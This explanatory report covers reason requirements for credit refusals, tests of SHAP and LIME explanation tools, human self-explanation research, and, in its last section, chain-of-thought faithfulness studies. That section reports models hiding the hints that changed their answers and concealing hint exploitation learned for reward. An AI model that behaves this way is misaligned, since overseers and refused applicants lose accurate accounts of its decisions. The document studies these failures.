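
### Which federal guidance still applies

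In the 2022 circular, the bureau also told lenders that they may not use a model, however complex, if they cannot give accurate reasons for its decisions. In a footnote, it warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them. In a second circular, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), the CFPB told lenders that use AI not to rely on its sample checklist when the listed reasons are inaccurate.

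The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". In the meantime, the bureau does not intend to prioritise action against companies that depart from the guidance, and it is reducing its enforcement to what statutes require.

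The legal duty remains. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the withdrawal did not change the Act, Regulation B, or the official interpretations, and that lawyers can still use the circulars' reasoning in court. The main loss is the explicit instruction to validate post-hoc explanations, which is not in the passages of the regulation that the circular quotes.

*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed in October 2026 over the bureau's removal or narrowing of three protections in Regulation B. The changes the bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination, not refusal notices.

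On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, so it still applies to an ordinary credit-scoring model at a large bank.

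### From a score to a letter

Suppose a card issuer accepts applicants whose predicted chance of default is 10% or less, and its model gives one applicant 18%. To explain the denial, the lender compares this applicant with others and uses a method such as SHAP to divide the difference in risk among the model's inputs.

The table shows the results of two comparisons in percentage points. The average applicant has a predicted risk of 8%, and applicants the lender only just accepted have a risk of 10%. For simplicity, the model adds up a separate effect for each input.

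| Input | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with people just accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest account | +3.5 | +0.6 |
| Recent credit applications | +2.2 | +2.0 |
| Card balances relative to limits | +1.9 | +2.4 |
| Number of open accounts | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Payments 30 days late | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| Payments 60 days late | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Payments 90 days late | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| Income | −2.5 | −1.4 |
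| **Total** | **+10.0** | **+8.0** |

The main reason depends on which applicants the lender uses for comparison. A short credit history ranks first against the average applicant, but sixth against people who were only just accepted, because many of them also have short histories. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports that official guidance allows either comparison. Each column is correct for its own comparison, but Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval threshold, which favours the second.

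Explanation tools can also split one reason across several correlated inputs. A payment that is 90 days late was 30 and 60 days late first, so the three late-payment inputs tend to rise together and each account for part of the effect. In the first comparison they add 3.4 points in total, almost as much as the top reason, but none of them ranks in the top four. A letter listing the four inputs that added the most would not mention late payments, so it would arguably omit a principal reason even though every figure behind it was right.

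A lender can also rank the scores incorrectly. If it ranks them by size and ignores the sign, income comes second in the first column. The letter would then list income as a reason against the applicant, even though it lowered the predicted risk.

Lenders usually translate inputs into standard reasons, or "reason codes", and often group related inputs first. Regulators discourage listing more than four reasons. Grouping the three late-payment inputs helps here, because both comparisons then produce the same four reasons, though in a different order. But the applicant loses detail. If the only error in the file is a payment wrongly recorded as 90 days late, the reason "late payments" gives them less information for finding it.

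A badly chosen group can also hide a reason. If the lender combined income and card balances under "ability to pay", the −2.5 and +1.9 would sum to −0.6, and the letter would no longer mention the high balances. The model may also be only part of the decision. If the lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy on file, it has to name that rule in the letter, regardless of the model's inputs.

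### The FinRegLab evaluation

Blattner and Spiess, then both at Stanford, worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, to test how well explanation tools identify the inputs behind a loan refusal. JPMorgan Chase was among FinRegLab's funders for the project. FinRegLab published the study, which NIST's Playbook cites, in April 2022 and expanded it in July 2023. Vendors have had years to change their tools since then, so the study is a better guide to the errors a lender should look for than to any current product.

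The data came from one of the three national credit bureaus and covered about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. Half of it was used to train models and half to test them. The models predicted whether a person would seriously default on any card, or go bankrupt, within two years of opening the new card.

The researchers built two simple models with 44 inputs each, a logistic regression and a small neural network. They also built two complex models with 652 inputs each, a set of boosted decision trees and a larger neural network. The boosted trees were better than the logistic regression at telling defaulters from non-defaulters, with an AUROC of 0.871 compared with 0.820.

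This gap counts somewhat against Rudin's view that simple models need not be less accurate on tables of data, but the researchers spent little time refining any of the models by hand. One vendor submitted a model with 20 inputs that it had designed to be easier to interpret. The study does not name the vendors' models, but the weakest of the six scored 0.844, so this one scored at least that and closed at least nearly half of the gap.

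Five companies used their tools to name four reasons for each of 3,000 refusals, and the researchers added four open-source versions. Six of the nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME. Nobody knew the models' true reasons, so Blattner and Spiess used two indirect tests of fidelity:

1. **Similar applicants.** They looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs, and checked whether the model would accept that person. If it would, something else must have mattered.
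2. **Improved inputs.** They changed the four named inputs in the applicant's favour, within the range seen in the data, and measured how far the predicted risk fell.

They ran the same tests on four inputs chosen at random. "Raw SHAP" in the table covers the four tools that ranked inputs by how much each raised the risk.

| Result | Raw SHAP | LIME | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: similar applicants accepted (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
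| Complex models: accepted after improvements (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: similar applicants accepted | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: accepted after improvements | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, raw SHAP did far better than LIME, which barely beat random choice. A lender that used LIME on those models could have sent out letters with reasons little better than guesses. On the logistic regression, LIME did better than raw SHAP in the second test, perhaps because LIME's explanations are linear. A vendor that had tested its tool only on a simple model could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about how well it explains a complex one.

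The tools also differed in how they ranked inputs, so the results don't compare SHAP and LIME alone. Two of the three LIME tools ranked inputs by size and ignored the sign, the mistake that would wrongly identify the applicant's income as the problem in the example. The two SHAP tools that did this also did worse on complex models, with 15% to 24% of similar applicants accepted. But ignoring the sign can't explain the whole difference between SHAP and LIME, because even the best LIME tool had 20% accepted, compared with 6% for the worst raw SHAP tool.

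The first test can make a false reason look good. In the earlier landlord example, the software refused people because of evictions, but its letters gave short rental histories as the reason. It refused 45 of the 50 applicants with short histories, so only 10% of "similar applicants" would be accepted, compared with 50% of all applicants.

The second test should catch this, since a longer rental history would change nothing. Blattner and Spiess made the test stricter by also improving the inputs most closely correlated with the named ones. Improving the inputs that raw SHAP named always lowered the risk by more than improving these substitutes did. For the inputs that LIME named, this was true in only 56% of comparisons on the complex models.

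### How far the tools agreed

Two lenders with the same model could still send an applicant different letters if they used different explanation tools. On the logistic regression, pairs of raw SHAP tools agreed on an average of 2.4 of their four inputs. On the complex models, they agreed on 1.8, and pairs of LIME tools agreed on only 0.3.

Blattner and Spiess report that much of the disagreement among the better tools disappears when related inputs are grouped, but their figures only partly support this. Grouping inputs by the kind of information, such as loan balances or severe delinquency, raised agreement between raw SHAP tools on complex models from 1.8 to 2.25 out of four, which removed only about a fifth of the disagreement. Grouping by type of loan raised agreement to 3.1, but there were only four types, and a refusal letter that said "credit card" would not tell an applicant much.

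Changing the model changed the reasons even more. For the same applicant, the inputs that raw SHAP named for the boosted trees and for the larger neural network overlapped by only 30%, although the two models were about equally accurate. The models may rely on different inputs, so this is not necessarily a fault in the tool. Either way, a lender that replaces its model can't carry over its old explanations or test results.

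No tool was best at every task. Some companies also used their tools to find which inputs caused differences in predicted risk between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Several did this well, but removing the few inputs they identified barely reduced the differences and made the models noticeably less accurate. Automated searches for a fairer model worked better, without starting from a list of causes.

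Regulators are concerned about such differences. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a November 2026 Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair practices. A lender that accurately names rental history in its letters would still have to check whether it acts as such a proxy.

The study did not compare finished letters, the last step of the process, with the model, because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs and few of the companies offered to translate inputs into reason codes. The two tests also rank tools only against one another and against simple benchmarks, so a tool that came first could still have missed the most important reason.

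### Reasons and advice

A true reason for a refusal may be useless as advice. In the example, late payments stay on a credit report for years, and the applicant can't speed up the aging of an account. Within a few months, the applicant could pay down card balances and stop applying for credit. If this brought both inputs to the level of people just accepted, the predicted risk would fall from 18% to 13.6%, and the lender would still refuse.

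Blattner and Spiess tested this separately by asking companies to find changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each refused applicant accepted within a year. They then ran the models on the altered applications.

| Model | Average number of changes proposed | Applicants accepted after the changes | Changes outside the range seen in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
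| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The averages hide large differences between tools. One tool got 98% of applicants accepted by the boosted trees, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per person. The most successful tool on the larger neural network proposed 538, which no one could follow. On the logistic regression, one tool got every applicant accepted with four changes each, but more than half of those changes were larger than any the researchers had seen over a year.

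The task was hard partly because the sample included people far above the 10% limit, who may have no realistic way to be accepted within a year. Complex models also spread their weight over hundreds of inputs, so changing a few has little effect.

The companies' advice often overlapped little with the reasons they had given. For both complex models, the typical applicant's reasons and advice shared one input, and for more than a third of applicants they shared none. Both lists can still be correct, because the reasons explain the decision and the advice describes a way to change it. A lender that wants to offer both should put them under separate headings. Otherwise it may be tempted to replace a true reason, such as late payments, with one the applicant can act on, which Regulation B does not allow.

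The lender can test the advice by running the model on the changed application, but people's finances do not change one input at a time. Blattner and Spiess give the example of someone who is advised to pay off credit cards and does so by taking out a personal loan. The card balances fall, the loan balance rises, and the person's risk of default may hardly change. The lender could also replace its model before the applicant applies again, so it should not present even well-tested advice as a promise.

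### Colorado and the European Union

An applicant who wants to correct a mistake may need the data more than the reasons. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They will also have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or new account, and give them a way to correct errors. An applicant could then find the payment wrongly recorded as 90 days late, which the reason "late payments" would not reveal. But a list of 652 inputs would not show which ones mattered, so the applicant would still need the reasons.

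The European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

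This wording is closer than Regulation B's to NIST's Meaningful principle. But it does not expressly require the lender to name the factors the model actually scored, and it has no equivalent of the US rule against leaving out a principal reason. A European lender could more easily satisfy it with a readable account that nobody had checked against the model.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But the right depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those rules for credit scoring and similar uses until as late as December 2027. If that happens, refused borrowers might not be able to rely on Article 86 in practice until then.

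## How well do people explain their own decisions?

Doctors, judges and forensic scientists also make high-stakes decisions, and the public expects them to give reasons. Phillips and colleagues therefore reviewed psychological research to see how well people meet the four principles. They concluded that people have "only limited ability" to do so, and offered this as a benchmark for AI systems. The review covered how people explain their own judgements, such as a diagnosis, but not how they explain outside events, such as why the sky is blue.

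### Putting a judgement into words

People readily give reasons, which is all the explanation principle requires, but doing so can make their judgement worse. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* describes the classic experiment, which Schooler and Engstler-Schooler published in 1990. Participants watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery. Half of them then described the robber, while the other half listed US states and capitals. When everyone tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs, those who had described him were 25% worse at it.

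Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. The effect is real but probably smaller than it first seemed. In *Registered Replication Report* (2014), people who described the robber straight after the video were only 4% less likely to identify him, while those who waited 20 minutes before describing him were 16% less likely. The first result came from 31 laboratories and the second from 22 of them, according to APS's *First-of-Its-Kind Registered Replication Report Examines Verbal Overshadowing Effect*. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* also found the effect with different materials.

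In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to judge strawberry jams. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert tasters than those who did not. A second study, of 243 students choosing college courses, had a similar result. Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons can lead people to focus on poor criteria. But expert opinion is a debatable standard for taste, since a student who likes a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake.

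As people become experts, their judgements become more automatic and harder to put into words. Phillips and colleagues compare this with the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability in AI. The comparison does not hold for post-hoc tools such as SHAP, which leave the model's output unchanged.

### Jurors and forensic evidence

To judge whether human explanations are meaningful, Phillips and colleagues ask whether listeners reach the conclusion the speaker intended and whether they agree on what that conclusion was. Their main example is forensic scientists who explain evidence to jurors. They cite a 2015 report by Jackson and others, which found that most types of explanation these scientists give are misleading or easy to confuse. Proposed improvements to these explanations have not worked consistently.

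A well-known confusion about probability can arise when a scientist testifies that one person in 10,000 would match a partial DNA profile from a crime scene, and that the defendant matches. A juror may conclude that there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the DNA came from someone else. But in a city of 500,000 people, about 50 others would match too. Without any other evidence, the chance that the defendant is the source is about 1 in 51, or 2%.

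If every juror made this mistake, they would all agree and all be wrong. Agreement among listeners is therefore weak evidence that they have understood an explanation, whether it comes from an expert or from software.

### Reasons people do not know

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the best-known evidence on explanation accuracy in people. In one experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none gave position as a reason. When asked about it directly, nearly all the shoppers denied that position had influenced them.

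In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. One pair, "ocean-moon", was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers, giving reasons such as "My mother uses Tide" instead.

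People also cited influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the description believed it had added to the impact. Students who had read the shortened version predicted almost the same effect.

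Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of what causes behaviour of that kind, and that an outsider could offer the same theory. On this view, people are right about their reasons only when the true cause is obvious.

The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Comparing groups also can't show which individuals gave a false reason. On average, about half of the students who gave a target answer after a cue would have given it anyway, so "My mother uses Tide" may have been the real reason for some students.

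### Defending a choice they did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) described a way to catch people giving false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

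In only 46 of 354 trials (13%) did participants notice at the time that the face they had chosen had been switched for another. Counting switches they reported afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. They explained the switched choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some of their reasons applied only to the face they had not chosen, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman praised her dark hair. Others applied only to the original choice, such as a smile when the face in the participant's hand was solemn.

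The researchers call this choice blindness. In a later test with jam and tea, Hall and colleagues (2010) found that people noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people noticed no more than half.

These experiments show that people can give convincing reasons for a choice they never made, so fluency and confidence are poor evidence that an explanation is true. They do not show that people's reasons for their real choices are false. Participants probably had little at stake in choosing between two strangers' faces, whereas a judge would presumably notice a switched verdict. A tester could run the same test on software that writes refusal letters, by giving it the opposite decision and checking whether the letter is just as persuasive.

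Phillips and colleagues also cite a 2008 brain-imaging study that found signs of a decision up to 10 seconds before people were aware of making it. Participants chose freely between two buttons, and the early signals predicted their choice only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Signals that weak might reflect a leaning that the person could still overrule, or a habit such as alternating between the buttons. Participants also had no good reason to prefer either button, so the study is weak evidence about whether doctors know the reasons for their diagnoses.

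Psychologists also dispute the wider evidence for unconscious influences on decisions. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, identify problems in how researchers measure what people are aware of. According to Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, they argue in a later book that much of the evidence for unconscious decision-making fails to replicate. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept the criticism of the measurements but think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for such influences.

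### When people do know their reasons

People explain their decisions much better when they can see the possible reasons. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as its size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the participants' choices.

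The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average prediction was 0.44, and none predicted above 0.80.

About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding these participants lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

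Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's claim that an outsider could do just as well. They showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for accuracy. These observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so participants seem to have known something about their choices that the observers could not infer. That knowledge may have come from remembering similar past choices rather than from introspection. The difference hardly matters for NIST's purposes, because the principle requires a correct explanation however the speaker arrives at it.

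The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real causes were noticeable and plausible, as the nine attributes were. Morris and colleagues had also told participants to pay attention to how they chose. A loan officer might therefore report accurately how much income and debt counted, but miss the influence of an applicant's accent, which is not on the form. An auditor looking for discrimination would most need to know about that influence.

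Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the measured traits reliably predicted it. These traits included people's ratings of their own self-insight, so a manager could not tell which staff explain their decisions accurately by asking them how well they know themselves.

### Knowing when they might be wrong

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the best-known evidence that people misjudge their own ability. In Kruger and Dunning's experiments, published in 1999, people in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but guessed that they were at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the ability to notice it.

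Much of this pattern could appear even if poor performers were no worse than anyone else at judging themselves. If everyone guessed the 62nd percentile, whatever their score, the bottom quarter, at about the 12th percentile on average, would overestimate by 50 points, and the top quarter, at about the 88th, would underestimate by 26.

Luck adds to the effect. Some people land in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, so an accurate guess about their usual ability looks inflated. Researchers can reduce this problem by using one test to sort people into groups and another to check their guesses.

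People are better at judging their particular answers than at judging how they rank against others. Phillips and colleagues report that people often know when they have made an error, even if nobody tells them. In a recent study of face perception, people did not reliably predict their accuracy, but their estimates fell when the task became harder.

How well an eyewitness's confidence predicts accuracy depends on when someone asks about it. Older research found only a weak relationship between the two. Later work that Phillips and colleagues cite found that confidence does predict accuracy if questioning has not influenced the witness and little time has passed since the event. If a police officer congratulates a hesitant witness on picking the suspect, the witness may feel certain, but the identification is no more accurate. A court would learn more from a record of the witness's confidence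 at the first line-up than from their confidence at trial.

### Should machines meet a human standard?

Some people would hold machines to a much higher standard than humans, while others think machines only need to be as good as humans. Phillips and colleagues do not take sides, and they point out that even the second view leaves open how to measure "as good as".

The psychological evidence mainly shows that self-report is unreliable, and a tester doesn't have to rely on software's account of itself. This weakens the case for leniency, which is that courts and banks already accept reasons from people who may not know why they made a decision, so it seems unfair to reject software for the same failing. Nisbett and Wilson showed that position influenced shoppers as a group, but they couldn't tell whether it had influenced a particular shopper because they couldn't erase her memory and have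 her choose again with the stockings in a different order. A landlord can run this kind of test on screening software by resubmitting an application without its eviction record.

Morris and colleagues needed 100 choices from each person and had to assume that the person used the same weights throughout. A company can freeze a copy of its software and run it thousands of times without affecting any applicant. With the vendor's cooperation, it can also inspect the model's internals. A company can reasonably hold software's reasons to a higher standard than a person's because it can check them far more thoroughly.

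Copying an explanation tool also makes its errors more harmful. A loan officer who gives false reasons misleads only their own applicants, but a faulty tool used at every branch could mislead applicants at all of them.

Comparing software with people is still useful when an organisation has to choose between them. If a company rejects its screening software because 10% of the refusal letters give the wrong main reason, it may go back to leasing staff whose reasons nobody has tested. It could first test the staff by showing 100 of them an application with an eviction record and another 100 the same application without the record. If 70 in the first group and 30 in the second refuse the application, the eviction record decided about 40 of the 70 refusals. If only 7 of those 70 staff mention the record, at least about 33 left out the reason that decided the case.

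A test that compares the software's explanations with the staff's could show that the software explains its decisions better, but both might still be too inaccurate to use. Regulation B applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so a US lender can't defend a false reason for denying credit by showing that its loan officers would have given one too.

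## Do language models describe their own reasoning accurately?

In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no AI system that could answer follow-up questions about a decision, as a loan officer can about a refusal. Language models now do this routinely. A landlord can ask a chatbot why it advised against an applicant, then ask whether a longer rental history would have helped. The chatbot's fluent replies satisfy the explanation principle, but they may be false.

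A language model can give its reasoning before or after its answer. Reasoning written first, called a chain of thought, can help produce the answer because the model draws on that text as it continues. An explanation written afterwards cannot have influenced the answer and may be only a plausible justification.

### The hint test

Much of the evidence on chains of thought comes from experiments in which a tester adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the steps:

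1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

faithfulness rate = (switched and acknowledged the hint) / (switched)

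Suppose a tester asks 200 questions. With a hint, the model picks the hinted option on 60 of them, including 10 where it also picked that option without the hint. The hint seems to have changed the other 50 answers. If the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning for 20 of those 50, the acknowledgment rate is 40%. For the remaining 30, its reasoning supports the hinted option without mentioning the hint.

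Some switches may be due to chance, because a model can give a different answer if asked the same question again. If 5 of the 50 answers would have changed to the hinted option anyway, and none of those 5 mentioned the hint, the true rate is 20 out of 45, or 44%. Young reduced this problem by using settings that make a model's output more repeatable.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. According to Young, they either gave models worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues systematically changed the models' answers but did not appear in the chains of thought.

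Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Training that rewarded right answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints to earn rewards, they disclosed this in their reasoning in less than 2% of cases.

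### How the results depend on the hint and the marking

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, and collected 10,276 switched answers. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each chain of thought depended on the hint to reach its answer. In a second method, Young searched the chains of thought for telltale words, such as "professor", and passed those without any to a panel of three other models. The table omits a sixth hint, which reordered the options, because it changed few answers.

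| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
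| Someone had got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6% on the same texts. They differed most on the hint that gave a professor's opinion, probably because a model can mention the opinion and then present its answer as its own work. The word search counts the mention as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for reasoning that depends on the hint might not. Young did not have people label a sample to check which method was more accurate.

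The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12, at 98.9%, under the word search and panel, but seventh, at 68.3%, under Claude. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude as the judge, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the marking was more generous and the model may have changed. A vendor's faithfulness rate therefore means little unless the vendor also publishes the hints and the marking rule.

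Young also searched for hint-related words in the reasoning and the final answer separately. The table shows five of the 12 models.

| Model | Acknowledged in the reasoning, according to Claude | Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
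| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Across all 12 models, hint words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that models systematically suppress what they have recognised. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the prompt told the models to select an answer, not to explain it, and there is little reason to mention a hint in a short reply. The gap still matters if an organisation tests the chain of thought but shows customers only the final answer, because customers never read the text it tested.

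### Is an incomplete account a false one?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can omit a hint and still be accurate about what it includes. Many things influence a language model's output at once, and a few paragraphs can't cover them all. When they ran the hint test on three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that omitted the hint. They then tested those chains of thought in other ways.

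In a test that Lanham and colleagues devised in 2023, the tester replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain of thought was contributing to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the chains of thought in many settings, and for 60% in one. In another test, researchers made the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning a step changed the answer in at least half of the chains of thought they could assess.

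They also measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the written reasoning. Suppose a model gives option C a 10% probability after the original question and its original reasoning. The tester adds a professor's hint to the question but keeps the original reasoning, and the probability rises to 30%, so the hint has a direct effect of 20 percentage points. The tester then removes the hint and substitutes the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. The probability is now 35%, so the hint's effect through the reasoning is 25 points, even though the professor doesn't appear in that reasoning. In the actual experiment, the effect through the reasoning was statistically significant for all three small models on every task when the hint came from a professor.

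The reasoning therefore affected the answer, but reasoning can do that and still leave out where the answer came from. For example, an employee who knows what the boss wants may look for supporting arguments and be persuaded by them. A colleague who hears only those arguments won't learn that the boss's wishes prompted them. Whether the omission matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. A US lender may not leave out a principal reason for refusing credit, so a chain of thought that omitted one would be a poor basis for a refusal letter, even if every sentence in it were true.

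Zaman and Srivastava's last argument is weaker. If a model omits a hint only for brevity, they reason, it should mention the hint in some of its attempts. With the professor hint, one model had a chance of nearly 90% of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. But if a model has only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint each time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is:

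1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81%

A model could therefore score well on this measure while omitting the hint nine times out of ten, and a person normally reads only one chain of thought. More attempts barely helped with two subtler hints, which the researchers take as evidence that the measure distinguishes brevity from unfaithfulness. But a very low chance of mentioning those hints would produce the same pattern. If the chance is 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is only 1.6%. Chen and colleagues also found that unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a lack of space does not seem to explain the omissions in the models they tested.

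The automated judge in Zaman and Srivastava's study was also poor at recognising mentions of hints. Only 36% of the texts it flagged mentioned a hint, and it flagged only 31% of the texts that did. The researchers repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained no hint-related words and reached the same conclusions.

### Are the hints too artificial?

Reasoning can be unfaithful even without tricks such as attaching a wrong answer to a question and crediting it to a professor, which users rarely do. Young cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that chains of thought were also frequently unfaithful in more natural settings.

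Artificial hints are a more serious problem for anyone measuring how often it happens. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A test that used only one kind of hint would have suggested that the model almost always or almost never acknowledges them.

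An organisation can design hints that resemble the influences it worries about. If a landlord uses a language model to screen tenants, a tester could add a note to some files saying the leasing manager dislikes the applicant, or change the applicant's name to one that suggests a different ethnic background. The tester would then count how often the recommendation changed and how often the reasoning mentioned the note or name. The result might not apply to other influences.

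### Reasoning that the task requires

A model given a hint can answer without working anything out, so it does not need the written reasoning. On a harder problem, a model may need to write down intermediate steps to reach a solution, and those steps should then influence the answer more. Lanham and colleagues found early support for this idea when they cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes. The effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

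In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easy and hard questions. They interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at various points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the same unfinished reasoning and judged whether it already indicated a final answer.

On MMLU, where most questions require only recall, the interrupted models often gave their eventual answer well before Gemini could identify it from the text. On GPQA, DeepSeek-R1's answers and Gemini's ability to identify them improved together. The researchers measured the difference between the two rates of improvement, where zero means they are equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.334 and 0.185, so its written reasoning lagged behind its answers even on GPQA's hard questions.

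Boppana and colleagues call a model's reasoning on easy questions "performative" because it reads like deliberation even though the model is already confident of its answer. They could cut up to 80% of the reasoning text on MMLU, and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. Even if every fact in the surplus text is correct, the text is a misleading account of the process if it appears to weigh four options when the model had settled on one at the start.

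Decisions about what to do show a similar mixture. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes use a model's internal activity to predict, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would use an external tool. Altering that activity reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model's written reasoning then often justified the new decision, much as participants in Johansson and colleagues' study gave reasons for choosing faces they had not chosen.

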